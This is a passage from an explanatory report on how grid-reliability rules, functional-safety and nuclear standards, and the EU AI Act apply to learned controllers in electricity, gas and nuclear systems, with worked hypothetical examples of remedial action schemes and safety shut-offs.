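The next version, CIP-010-5, will not help much. FERC approved it in March 2026, and Coyne gives its enforcement date as 1 July 2028. It drops the baseline list, partly because software that moves between virtual machines has no fixed installation to describe. The new text, NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments*, requires companies to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of cyber security controls, "as defined by the Responsible Entity". It lists software updates as an example of changes that may do so. New model weights that do not affect passwords, ports or logging would probably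 not need authorisation under this rule, however much they altered decisions about the grid.

Companies must also verify who supplied new software and that nobody has tampered with it. For a learned controller, these checks would confirm that the file came from the vendor unaltered, but they would not catch a faulty control policy from an honest vendor.

Alrich argues that an AI agent should never control or monitor the grid. He writes that a large language model is too complex to audit and that its supplier can never be sure it has fixed a fault. He particularly opposes rewriting CIP-004, the standard on staff access, to treat AI agents like vetted employees, which people in the industry had suggested to him. His concern about auditing is reasonable, though it applies less to a small policy with a few possible actions. He also writes that the grid needs "100% certainty" that an agent will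 never invent an emergency and switch off a line. Existing rules do not require that certainty of fixed logic. PRC-012 is written on the assumption that a scheme will sometimes misfire, and it limits the damage.

He sees no CIP problem with AI that only advises an authorised person, because the advice itself doesn't affect the grid within 15 minutes. That may be too lenient, since utilities commonly apply CIP to control-room displays and alarm systems, which also only inform people. The frozen alarms in Ohio also showed how much harm bad information can do.

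### Europe

The EU's system operation regulation, which also sets the frequency ranges and the N-1 duties, has a short article on what it calls special protection schemes. A transmission operator must make sure that each scheme acts selectively and reliably, and must consider the effects of a malfunction at the design stage. The scheme must be about as reliable as the primary protection on lines and transformers, and the operator must coordinate its settings with affected neighbours. These requirements resemble those in PRC-012. The main difference is that the operator assesses its own scheme and doesn't need outside approval first.

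Equipment that connects to the grid falls under three connection codes, all EU regulations from 2016, for generators, large customers and direct-current links. They require specified behaviour at the point of connection and mostly leave the method to the designer. For example, generators must reduce their output when the frequency rises above a threshold between 50.2 and 50.5 Hz. For a conventional generator the reduction is

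reduction = capacity × (frequency − threshold) ÷ (50 Hz × droop),

with droop between 2% and 12%. At 50.7 Hz, a 100 MW generator with a threshold of 50.2 Hz and a droop of 5% must cut 20 MW. A learned controller could do this job if it reproduced that line closely enough. It could not choose a different response because simulations favoured one.

To show compliance, owners test the real plant by feeding it signals, such as a simulated frequency rise, and recording its response. They use computer simulations for events that are impractical to stage, such as a nearby short circuit. Equipment certificates from an accredited certifier can replace some of this evidence. The largest plants receive permission in stages, first to energise, then to run for a limited period while the owner completes the tests, and finally to operate without a time limit.

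After receiving permission, the owner must still tell the grid operator before making any change to the plant's technical capabilities that may affect compliance, and the operator can ask for new tests after a modification. Because the duty to report depends on whether a change "may affect" compliance, an owner who believes that retraining the controller leaves the plant's capabilities unchanged has little reason to report it. Tests at a few standard points might not reveal a change. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for some of these control systems.

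### Standards for devices

Inverters and similar equipment have their own standards. IEEE 1547 describes how small generators on local distribution networks should behave, and IEEE 1547.1 describes the tests, in which a laboratory connects a sample device to an artificial grid and varies the voltage and frequency. UL 1741 is a product standard with a supplement that includes the IEEE 1547.1 tests, and a testing laboratory lists devices that pass. All three standards are voluntary, but US state regulators and utilities often require them for connection to the grid.

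The UL 1741 tests that the Blue Cut inverters passed predate the 2018 edition of IEEE 1547, which requires equipment to stay connected through many disturbances. IEEE 2800, published in 2022, sets requirements for larger solar, wind and battery plants on the transmission grid, but they are binding only once a grid operator or regulator adopts them. The standard applies to the whole plant as well as its individual inverters, which is an improvement because a plant-level controller can cause inverters that each passed a test to perform badly.

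NERC has since made a version of this duty binding. Coyne lists 1 October 2026 as the enforcement date for PRC-029-1, which requires solar, wind and battery plants to ride through voltage and frequency disturbances. Owners must use simulations, studies and settings to show that the design can ride through them, and recordings of actual disturbances to show that the plant did. Recordings would suit a learned controller well, since nobody has to understand the controller's policy to use them, but they are available only after a disturbance has occurred. Older plants may also have to install recorders first.

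IEC 62443 is an international series of standards on the cybersecurity of industrial control systems. Different parts cover the company that runs a plant, the firms that service it, the way a supplier develops products, and the products themselves. Independent bodies certify compliance with some of these parts. A certificate can show that a controller resists a specified level of attack, but not that it makes good control decisions.

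### Replacing a scheme's fixed logic with a learned policy

A hypothetical power station has three 300 MW units and two lines to the grid, each able to carry 600 MW. If one line opens while the station is at full output, the other has to carry 900 MW, so a remedial action scheme immediately trips one unit. The utility wants to replace this rule with a learned policy that uses 20 measurements, including wind and temperature. On a cold, windy day the remaining line might safely carry 750 MW, and the policy could reduce output by 150 MW instead of losing 300 MW.

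PRC-012 clearly applies. NERC treats a change to the conditions a remedial action scheme monitors, the actions it can take, or its logic (beyond correcting existing errors) as a functional modification. The utility has to submit its documents for the modification and wait for the reliability coordinator's approval.

The coordinator would first want the studies that support the design, with the list of events the scheme handles, the grid conditions studied, and proof that the actions keep the grid within limits. A few simulations of each line opening would be enough for the old rule. A policy that chooses a different cut for each day's weather needs many more, and PRC-012 does not specify how many or how the utility should pick them.

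The coordinator must also check that the logic connects the right actions to the right conditions. The old rule has two inputs, each line being open or closed, so an engineer can quickly check all four combinations. The learned policy uses 20 measurements. Even if each had only ten possible levels, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, too many to check individually. The utility must also disclose the settings and parameters that control the scheme. For a neural network, these could include thousands of weights, from which a reviewer could learn almost nothing.

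Accidental operation is easier to address than it looks. The old scheme could trip only one unit, so a misfire would remove 300 MW from the grid. A learned policy with access to all three units could remove 900 MW. The utility can solve this by wiring the policy to only one unit. The study then covers a loss of 300 MW again, whatever the neural network does. This physical limit is probably the utility's best argument in the review.

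The requirement covers only accidental operation after a single component malfunctions, but a policy can output a bad action while every component works, much as the inverters at Blue Cut followed their settings. NERC's explanatory text lets the coordinator decide which parts of a scheme count as components. A strict coordinator could count the policy as one and require the utility to assume that the policy might output anything, but the coordinator isn't obliged to do so.

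A failure to act is harder to guard against. If the policy does nothing, the surviving line carries 50% more than its rating. Owners often install two identical sets of equipment, which would protect against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the policy, because both copies would make it. A vote among three copies wouldn't help either. The utility could keep the old rule as a backup that trips a unit if the line is still overloaded a few seconds later, and NERC accepts automatic backups as a way to make a scheme dependable. That should work here because lines take time to heat up. If the scheme existed to prevent instability, there might be no time for a second attempt.

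The utility might try to have the scheme designated as limited impact, which would remove both requirements, but it would have to show that an overload on the surviving line could not spread. A site where an overload cannot spread would be a sensible first place to use a learned policy.

The reviewers may not have the right expertise. NERC suggests a panel with knowledge of planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment, but does not mention machine learning. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues, 2023), a report by an IEEE working group, includes gradual introduction, tests of the main risk scenarios and redundancy among its criteria for accepting AI in the field. The coordinator could use these criteria, but does not have to.

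After approval, the owner must analyse each operation of the scheme and decide, among other things, whether it "responded as designed". The owner can determine this factually for the old rule. But the learned policy's designers specified a reward and a training process, and never wrote down the correct response to particular conditions. The owner could still judge whether the line stayed within its rating, which PRC-012 also requires, but would be wise to agree on a fuller test with the coordinator beforehand.

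The largest gap concerns retraining, where a utility could defend at least three readings of PRC-012. If the weights are the scheme's logic, every new set needs a review. Retraining that fixes a known mistake might instead count as correcting an existing error, which needs no review. The utility could also compare the weights to a pickup level, the threshold at which a scheme acts. According to NERC's explanatory text, lowering an arming threshold from 500 MW to 450 MW, with no other change, is not a functional modification.

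The first reading seems right, because an engineer can predict the effect of moving one threshold, while retraining can move the boundary between acting and not acting anywhere in those 10²⁰ combinations. Under the alternatives, a policy retrained every month could go through 72 versions without review between two functional tests. If each version needs approval, and reviews take the full four months one after another, the utility can update its policy three times a year. It would also have to agree with the coordinator on what evidence each new version needs, because PRC-012 contains nothing specific to retraining.

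## Can a learned controller meet functional-safety and nuclear standards?

The reliability rules mostly concern the effect of automatic control on the grid. Functional-safety standards also cover how engineers specify, build and change a controller. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, and its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A learned controller that performed the safety function itself would have difficulty meeting IEC 61508 today. Companies can instead keep it outside the safety function and use a simpler system for protection. The standards allow this approach, which is often sensible but has a weakness.

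Independent bodies, not the IEC, certify products against IEC 61508, which is not a law. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, explains that UK companies normally show that established technology is safe by following recognised standards, and can argue from first principles where no such standard exists. IEC 61508 mainly concerns harm to people and the environment, so it matters more in gas plants and power stations than in transmission control rooms. Companies can also apply it to systems that protect equipment.

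### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and has seven parts. The first four are mandatory for anyone who claims to comply, according to *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026).

A hypothetical station that feeds gas from a high-pressure pipeline into a town's weaker pipes shows how the method works. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis of what could go wrong, how often, and with what result. Suppose they find that the control valve will stick open about once in five years, and that the rising pressure will then burst a pipe unless something intervenes. IEC 61508 does not supply a tolerable burst rate, so the company sets its own, which here is one burst in 100,000 years.

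The engineers then allocate the necessary risk reduction among the available protections. A mechanical relief valve vents excess gas but fails once in 100 attempts, so it cuts the expected bursts from 0.2 a year to 0.002. An automatic shut-off, made up of pressure sensors, a small computer and a second valve, has to do the rest. Its safety function is to stop the gas when the pressure gets too high. Engineers call each occasion on which it has to act a demand. If the two protections fail independently, the highest acceptable probability that the shut-off fails on a demand is

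0.00001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.005,

or one failure in 200 demands. The safety integrity level (SIL) then comes from a table in the standard.

| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probability of failure on demand applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the hourly failure rate applies to those that act more often or continuously. The shut-off needs SIL 2 because its target probability of failure on demand is 0.005.

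Nobody may claim a lower likelihood of failure for a single system than the lowest in the SIL 4 range. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition, keeps that limit because it is roughly the best that complex systems can achieve at present.

### Faults that no failure rate captures

Engineers can estimate from records how often valves stick and circuits burn out. But if a programmer enters the shut-off pressure as 61 bar instead of 16, this design fault will make the function fail on every demand, and a second identical unit will fail too.

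The IEC calls such faults systematic and accepts that nobody can generally put a probability on them, so it prescribes a process instead. For software, engineers write down the safety requirements, derive an architecture from them, divide it into modules, write the code and test at each stage. They trace every requirement to the design and every part of the design back to a requirement. Annexes grade dozens of techniques for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended", and an assessor with some independence from the project examines the result.

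By convention, a company that meets all the requirements may claim the numerical target. A SIL 3 claim for software means that the company followed a demanding process, not that anyone has observed the software failing less than once in 1,000 demands. The convention seems reasonable for code that people wrote from a specification, but it gives much less assurance about a controller built another way.

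### Why a trained network fits badly

Suppose the company replaces the shut-off's logic with a neural network trained on thousands of simulated pressure records that engineers have labelled "close" or "leave open". The original rule might have been to close the valve within two seconds when two of three sensors read above 16 bar. A reviewer could find and check the lines of code for that rule, but the network has no equivalent lines to check.

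According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged, the choice of training data takes the place of a specification in machine learning. The data do not list individual requirements, so an engineer cannot trace a particular behaviour to one. The network also cannot learn about situations that the data leave out, and it may learn imperfectly about those they include.

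Fixes can also interfere with each other. Engineers usually design safety measures so they can test each one separately. But adding training examples of a frozen sensor may change how the network responds to a real pressure surge, so engineers have to test everything again.

The program that multiplies the network's inputs by its weights fits the standard, because it is ordinary software that engineers can review in the usual way. However, the behaviour that matters for safety comes from the weights. Software testers often measure how much of the code their tests have run, but a simple network runs the same instructions for every input, so one test can cover all of its code and reveal almost nothing about its decisions.

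Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, also argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical testing might help in theory, but its use for safety-related software remains controversial.

Programmable controllers once faced comparable doubts. Lundteigen recounts that safety systems used simple electromechanical relays until the 1980s, and that many engineers distrusted software because it was less transparent, easier to change, and able to hide faults for years. The first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998, and industry now uses programmable safety systems widely. This history is a reason not to treat today's objections to learned controllers as permanent. The comparison is limited, however, because no one writes down the logic of a trained network. People did write the logic of the earlier programs,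 so better methods of writing and reviewing it could solve much of the problem.

### What IEC 61508 contains on AI

The software part of the 2010 edition has a table of architecture techniques with a row called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The table makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, but lists it as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, treats the row as covering AI in general. Perez Cerrolaza et al. (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for safety critical system*, similarly report that safety standards have not recommended AI techniques.

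IEC 61508 does not rule out AI, although *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) describes it as previously forbidden in this field. A company that wants to use a "not recommended" technique has to explain its reasons during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement, which would be hard at SIL 3.

The row also covers less than people often assume. It concerns only AI that corrects faults, and it was already in the 1998 edition, long before current machine learning. A vendor could fairly argue that the row does not apply to a learned shut-off, because a shut-off corrects no faults. This would help the vendor little, because the requirements for specification, traceability and testing would still apply.

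A neighbouring row gives dynamic reconfiguration the same grades. TR 5469 gives the example of a robot whose weights change as it learns. A controller that kept learning in service would therefore be "not recommended" above SIL 1 under this row too.

### The classes and levels in TR 5469

TR 5469 classifies AI by whether engineers have methods to show that it is safe and by how directly it is involved in the safety function.

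Existing functional-safety standards are enough for Class I technology. A learned formula might qualify if it is simple enough for an engineer to check every coefficient. Class II technology cannot fully meet those standards, but extra methods can compensate. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. The usage levels run from A to D. The examples below are hypothetical.

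| Usage level | Where the AI sits | Example in energy |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | A network that decides when to close a gas valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network that flags a drifting pressure sensor |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates shut-off logic |
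| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An optimiser that changes how often the shut-off must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A sales forecast on a separate computer |

At levels A to C, the AI may learn only during development, but at level D it can also learn in service. Class III technology has an accepted route only at level D.

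The scheme gives a company and its assessor common terms for discussing a system. But a neural network can belong to Class II or Class III depending on whether the extra methods are convincing, and TR 5469 contains no threshold for how convincing they must be, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about the learned shut-off.

TR 5469 is guidance, so a product cannot comply with it as it can with IEC 61508. It may still carry legal weight. Ladkin points out that courts look to IEC documents for the profession's view of good practice, whether or not their text is mandatory.

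Ladkin also doubts that TR 5469's picture of an AI system suits control. He argues that the report describes something more like an oracle, with a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that consults it to produce, for example, a prediction. His example of a control system is an MD-11 airliner that NASA flew with engine thrust alone. A neural network turned the pilot's ordinary commands into thrust, and sensors fed the aircraft's response back to the network as its next input. A grid controller resembles that network, since every action it takes changes what it will measure next.

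The criticism is fair but limited. TR 5469 uses prediction only as an example, as Ladkin acknowledges, and a separate passage explains why simple limits on the output may be inadequate for physical systems that respond slowly to their controls. But the report's diagram of how an AI system works leaves out feedback loops, as a note beneath it states.

### The next edition, and a missing companion

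The third edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes. The IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 applies the standard to Class I software and, in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II software. The draft gives no equivalent route for Class III software, although a company could still apply a SIL to the hardware that runs it.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) records that voting on the new software part closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the whole edition. Until then, companies work to the 2010 edition.

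It is less clear what will happen to the old AI row. TR 5469 describes it as under review, and the IEC's list of main changes to the software part mentions regression testing and new rules for development tools but not AI. An earlier draft of that part, on the page for BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, lists Classes II and III in its scope without making clear whether the standard covers them. (BSI is the British standards body.)

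TS 22440 is supposed to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements. BSI says the project is needed because existing standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover AI within a safety function, conventional functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used as a development tool. Companies will have to use TS 22440 alongside the existing standards.

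That series was still in draft in 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists 11 April as the closing date for comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples. A committee draft normally has further stages to pass, so the new IEC 61508 could appear before the document that its Class II route depends on. A company with a learned safety function would then be allowed to follow requirements that were not yet final.

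### Gas networks, process plants and IEC 61511

IEC 61508 is written largely for makers of safety equipment. IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to companies that own and build process plants, including oil and gas plants and non-nuclear power stations. Its central term is "safety instrumented system", which means a system of sensors, a logic solver and final elements such as valves. The automatic shut-off at the gas station is an example.

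Under IEC 61511, the owner's work starts with assessing hazards and allocating safety functions to layers of protection. It continues through a written safety specification, design, installation and validation, and ends only when the plant closes. For any modification, the owner must return to the appropriate earlier step. Most owners buy a logic solver that already meets IEC 61508 and program it in a restricted language. A neural network probably could not be written in such a language, and IEC 61511 requires developers who use unrestricted languages to follow the software part of IEC 61508.

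Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect companies to put AI inside a safety function only in rare cases. They see more immediate uses in supporting work, such as checking a new hazard analysis against past ones or sorting failure reports. For the rare cases, they add life-cycle steps that existing functional-safety standards do not cover, including data preparation, training, monitoring for changes in the input data, and decisions about retraining.

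They also propose that during operation one component monitors the AI and a human supervisor decides whether to retrain it offline and test it again. They present no field results for this concept. A supervisor could reasonably decide whether to retrain the AI next month, but no person could be relied on to catch a bad decision by a shut-off that has two seconds to act.

### Letting the learned part optimise

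More usually, the shut-off remains conventional. A learned controller chooses the station's normal operating pressure, perhaps to store more gas in the pipes before a cold evening. If the pressure reaches 16 bar, the certified shut-off closes its valve regardless of the learned controller's output. The certifier can assess the shut-off without understanding the neural network. TR 5469 includes this pattern, and similar ones in which a simple backup controller takes over or a supervisor limits the AI's output. Software filters that check each action before it takes effect are another version of this approach.

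The optimiser and the shut-off need to be separate. If they use the same pressure sensor, a single fault can cause the optimiser to raise the pressure and also prevent the shut-off from detecting the rise. They should not share a computer or a valve either, unless the engineers can show that a failure in either part cannot disable the other.

It also needs protection that intervenes while a safe state is still reachable, because TR 5469 warns that a system with inertia may be unable to stop when it reaches a limit. But if the protection's limits are too tight, the learned controller will mostly copy them and the company will gain nothing from having it.

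The gas station has a fairly good safe state, because closing the valve prevents the burst, although it also leaves the town without gas. A transmission grid has fewer safe states that are as dependable, as the 2003 cascade showed, so the argument that relays will prevent harm from a controller's mistakes is weaker than the same argument about a gas valve.

IEC 61508 also bars a company from assuming that an uncertified control system will have fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 11 years, and it requires evidence for the rate the company uses. The once-in-five-years estimate for the gas station is within that limit, but it came from experience with the old controller, and a learned controller has no such record.

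### When optimisation creates more demands

The calculation for the shut-off depended on how often it would have to act. A learned optimiser can change that without touching the shut-off.

Suppose the new controller earns its reward by storing as much gas as possible, and so runs the pipes close to 16 bar. Small disturbances that the old controller absorbed now reach the limit. Demands rise from one in five years to two a year, and each would burst a pipe if both protections failed. The expected number of bursts is now about

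2 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.0001 a year,

or one in 10,000 years. That is ten times the rate the company had decided to tolerate. The shut-off works exactly as well as before, and its SIL 2 certificate is still valid.

To return to the tolerable rate, the shut-off could fail no more than once in 2,000 demands, which is in the SIL 3 range. With more than one demand a year, it also no longer counts as a low-demand function, so the engineers would have to repeat the assessment using the targets for failures per hour.

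TR 5469 illustrates usage level C with almost this case, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Level C seems right for the optimiser because it can push the pressure up even though it runs on its own computer. A vendor might prefer to call it level D because of that separation. The level matters because a Class III network has no accepted route at level C.

A controller that learned to keep the pressure steadier might instead halve the demands and make the station safer. The company has to find out whether its controller increases or reduces demands, and simulations may not show this if they leave out the small disturbances that cause the trips.

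A fixed limit on the optimiser is probably the best defence. Simple logic that prevents it from setting a pressure above 14 bar would preserve the margin whatever the network learns, but would reduce the amount of gas stored. The company could instead assume two demands a year from the start and pay for a better shut-off.

The owner should count demands on the safety system in either case, since IEC 61511 requires owners to compare the actual demand rate with the one they assumed. At the old rate of one demand every five years, the chance of two or more in a single year is less than 2%, so a second trip in the first year would be good reason to suspect the new controller. A first year with no trips would be much weaker evidence that the rate had not risen.

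All these figures concern one station, and a SIL calculation for a single function does not include the risk of many stations shutting off at once. If a company installed the same optimiser at 200 stations, many shut-offs might close on the same cold evening, much as the Californian inverters stopped together.

### Nuclear power stations

Nuclear regulators have long insisted on separating control from protection. A reactor's control system keeps it at the desired power, and its protection system shuts it down when a measurement crosses a limit. US regulations require the two to be separate enough that the protection system keeps the reliability, redundancy and independence it needs after a failure in the control system.

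The IEEE 603 standard sets detailed requirements for nuclear safety systems. Among other things, a safety system must still work after any single failure within it, and other systems must not be able to disable it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has incorporated the 1991 edition into its regulations, which makes it binding for many plants, whereas industrial companies often follow IEC 61508 by choice.

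An example with shared sensors shows why this is demanding. Suppose a reactor has four power sensors, and any two high readings will shut it down. One sensor sticks at a low value. If the control system uses that sensor, it will raise the power to correct a shortfall that does not exist. The same fault has then made protection necessary and deprived the protection system of a sensor. The designers must assume that another sensor also fails, which leaves two, just enough to shut the reactor down. If there had been only three sensors, one would remain and the reactor would not shut down.

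A learned controller could make this analysis harder, because it might use hundreds of plant measurements and respond to a bad one in ways nobody expected. Its designers could avoid much of this difficulty by giving it separate sensors or limiting how far and how fast it can change the reactor's power.

Many countries outside the United States use IEC standards for nuclear plants. IEC 61513, the nuclear counterpart of IEC 61508, covers all instrumentation and control systems important to safety. Engineers place functions in categories A, B and C by their importance to safety, and systems in corresponding classes, instead of using SILs. IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions, which include reactor shutdown. It calls for software with simple, predictable behaviour and for verification by people independent of its developers. A neural network would face the same problems here as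 under IEC 61508, and its developers would have less room to argue for alternative ways of meeting the standard.

A learned controller is more likely to meet the standards in equipment that is not important to safety, such as parts of the steam and turbine plant. Even there, a poor decision could trip the turbine and then the reactor. Each unnecessary trip would add to the demand rate on the protection system and might suddenly remove 1,000 MW or more from the grid.

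### Guidance on AI from nuclear regulators

IEC TR 63468, a 2023 technical report, covers AI in nuclear instrumentation, control and electrical systems and grades applications by their degree of autonomy. Like TR 5469, it sets no requirements.

The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI uses its own four levels to describe how work is divided between a person and an AI system. At the first level, the AI provides insights to a person who decides. At the second, it works more closely with the person, for example by recommending actions. At the third, the AI decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it decides without human intervention. The autonomous controllers discussed here begin at the third level. The NRC does not use these levels as a licensing test.

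In September 2024, the US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint, non-binding paper of principles. They advise developers to consider both how much autonomy an AI has and how serious its failure would be. They also favour building on existing nuclear engineering practice and designing the surrounding system so that the plant stays safe if the AI goes wrong. This last recommendation is close to the separation that nuclear rules already require.

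### Microreactors without an operator on site

The strongest commercial pressure for autonomy in nuclear power comes from microreactors, which produce perhaps a few megawatts for a mine, a military base or a remote town. Staffing one control-room post around the clock takes about five people. If they cost $1 million a year, they add roughly 13 cents to each megawatt-hour from a 1,000 MW reactor that runs 90% of the time. For a 5 MW microreactor that runs as often, they add about $25. Developers therefore want to run several reactors from one distant control room, or to let each run by itself.

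US rules for conventional nuclear plants were an obstacle to autonomous control. When President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations in May 2025, the rules required a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever a reactor was running, and allowed only licensed operators to move the controls. The order called for final rules within 18 months, by November 2026, and for a faster process to license microreactors in large numbers.

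The NRC had already proposed simpler operator licensing for plants that would stay safe without any action by their operators. The proposal was part of its October 2024 draft of Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. A plant could qualify through its physical design, since in many designs the nuclear reaction slows as the fuel heats up, and the surroundings carry away the remaining heat without pumps. Such a reactor might run with very little human attention on fixed, ordinary control logic, so a case for autonomous operation need not involve a learned controller.

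The same draft would have allowed reactors to change their output to follow demand on the grid, as long as an operator, an automatic control system or a protection system could immediately reject a request that threatened safe operation. A learned grid controller could then request another 2 MW from a reactor, but it could not override a rejection.

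## What do AI laws and official guidance add for energy systems?

Reliability and functional-safety rules apply to a controller because of the job it does, while the EU's AI Act applies because of the technology it uses. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules people wrote, so a remedial action scheme with hand-written logic falls outside it. If the owner replaces that logic with a trained neural network, the Act may apply. In North America, most AI-specific material for utilities is voluntary guidance.

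The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A utility that trains its own controller is therefore a provider. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that supply the EU market, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### When a controller is "high-risk"

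The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a grid controller is high-risk therefore depends largely on whether it qualifies as a "safety component".

Under the original 2024 definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The Act did not define a safety function. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps both tests but adds that a component fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The provider determines that purpose. The amendment also excludes AI used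 solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The optimiser at the hypothetical gas station is an awkward case. Its purpose is to store more gas, so it has no safety function. Whether its failure would endanger anyone depends on how much credit the shut-off gets, and a vendor would argue that the shut-off removes the danger. But in that example the optimiser made a burst pipe ten times as likely even though the shut-off worked perfectly, which is a good reason to treat the optimiser's failure as dangerous.

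Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. This description fits a fire alarm but not a learned version of automatic generation control, because a grid cannot run for long without balancing. Although recitals only help to interpret the law, a strict reading of this one would exclude some of the most important controllers.

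### The Commission's examples

The European Commission tried to settle such questions in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, two months before the amendment became law. The guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. None appears to have come out by early December.

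The draft concentrates on purpose. It counts AI as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous condition, limiting damage or supervising another safety system. Tools that only inform or optimise do not count. The examples for electricity include these:

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
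| Cameras, radar and drone control that guard a site | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection during grid operation | Yes | Supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown |
| Warnings to the control centre of a coming outage | No | One precaution among several, and does not act by itself |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |
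| Demand forecasts for optimising the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Monitoring for cyberattacks | No | Serves only cybersecurity |

The draft's decision to classify anomaly detection as high-risk but not outage warnings seems hard to justify, since both alert an operator to a problem. The draft excludes the warning tool partly because it does not act by itself, even though, under an earlier passage, human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk. The Commission also accepts that a bad imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt supply. Like the warning tool, the alarm software that failed in Ohio before the 2003 blackout was only one of several precautions.

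None of the electricity examples is a controller that acts on the grid by itself. A learned remedial action scheme that cuts generation to save an overloaded line would probably be high-risk, because it limits physical damage. Topology control is less clear, because the same switching software, operating the same breakers, protects lines if a vendor sells it to relieve overloads but is an optimiser if the vendor sells it to reduce redispatch costs. The optimiser should still be high-risk under the amended Act if bad switching could endanger people, and the Act takes precedence over the guidelines. The final guidelines need to explain how that failure test works for controllers.

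The draft narrows the category in two other ways. First, assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so the separate protection that helps a company under IEC 61508 may also take its AI out of the high-risk category. Second, the AI counts as high-risk only if its user is an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. A vendor may not know which of its customers have been identified, so the Commission suggests that vendors can build to the high-risk requirements anyway, or that customers can demand compliance in their contracts without revealing their status.

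A national transmission operator is very likely to be on the list, but the owner of a 10 MW solar plant may well not be. If 200 such owners installed the same learned controller, none of them might be using a high-risk system, yet a shared flaw could remove 2,000 MW of generation at once. The Blue Cut fire in California revealed this kind of failure, which a test applied to one owner at a time will miss.

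Nuclear power is mostly outside point 2. The draft excludes safety components used in nuclear energy production, but leaves open whether those in a nuclear plant's electrical equipment could be included.

### What the provider has to do

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the technical standards and national bodies needed for compliance were late, the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. Systems in service before the new date will come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which gives companies some reason to install early.

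Take the hypothetical power station where a trained policy decides how much output to cut when a line opens. If the station were in the EU and the policy were high-risk, its provider would have these main duties:

- **Risk management.** The provider must identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, and test the policy against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand.
- **Data.** Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and suited to the place of use. Simulations of mild weather would not be enough for a policy that relies on cold wind to cool a line.
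- **Records.** The provider must write technical documentation and build in automatic logging, so that investigators can later see what the policy measured and what it did.
- **Human oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** These must reach an "appropriate" level, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use.

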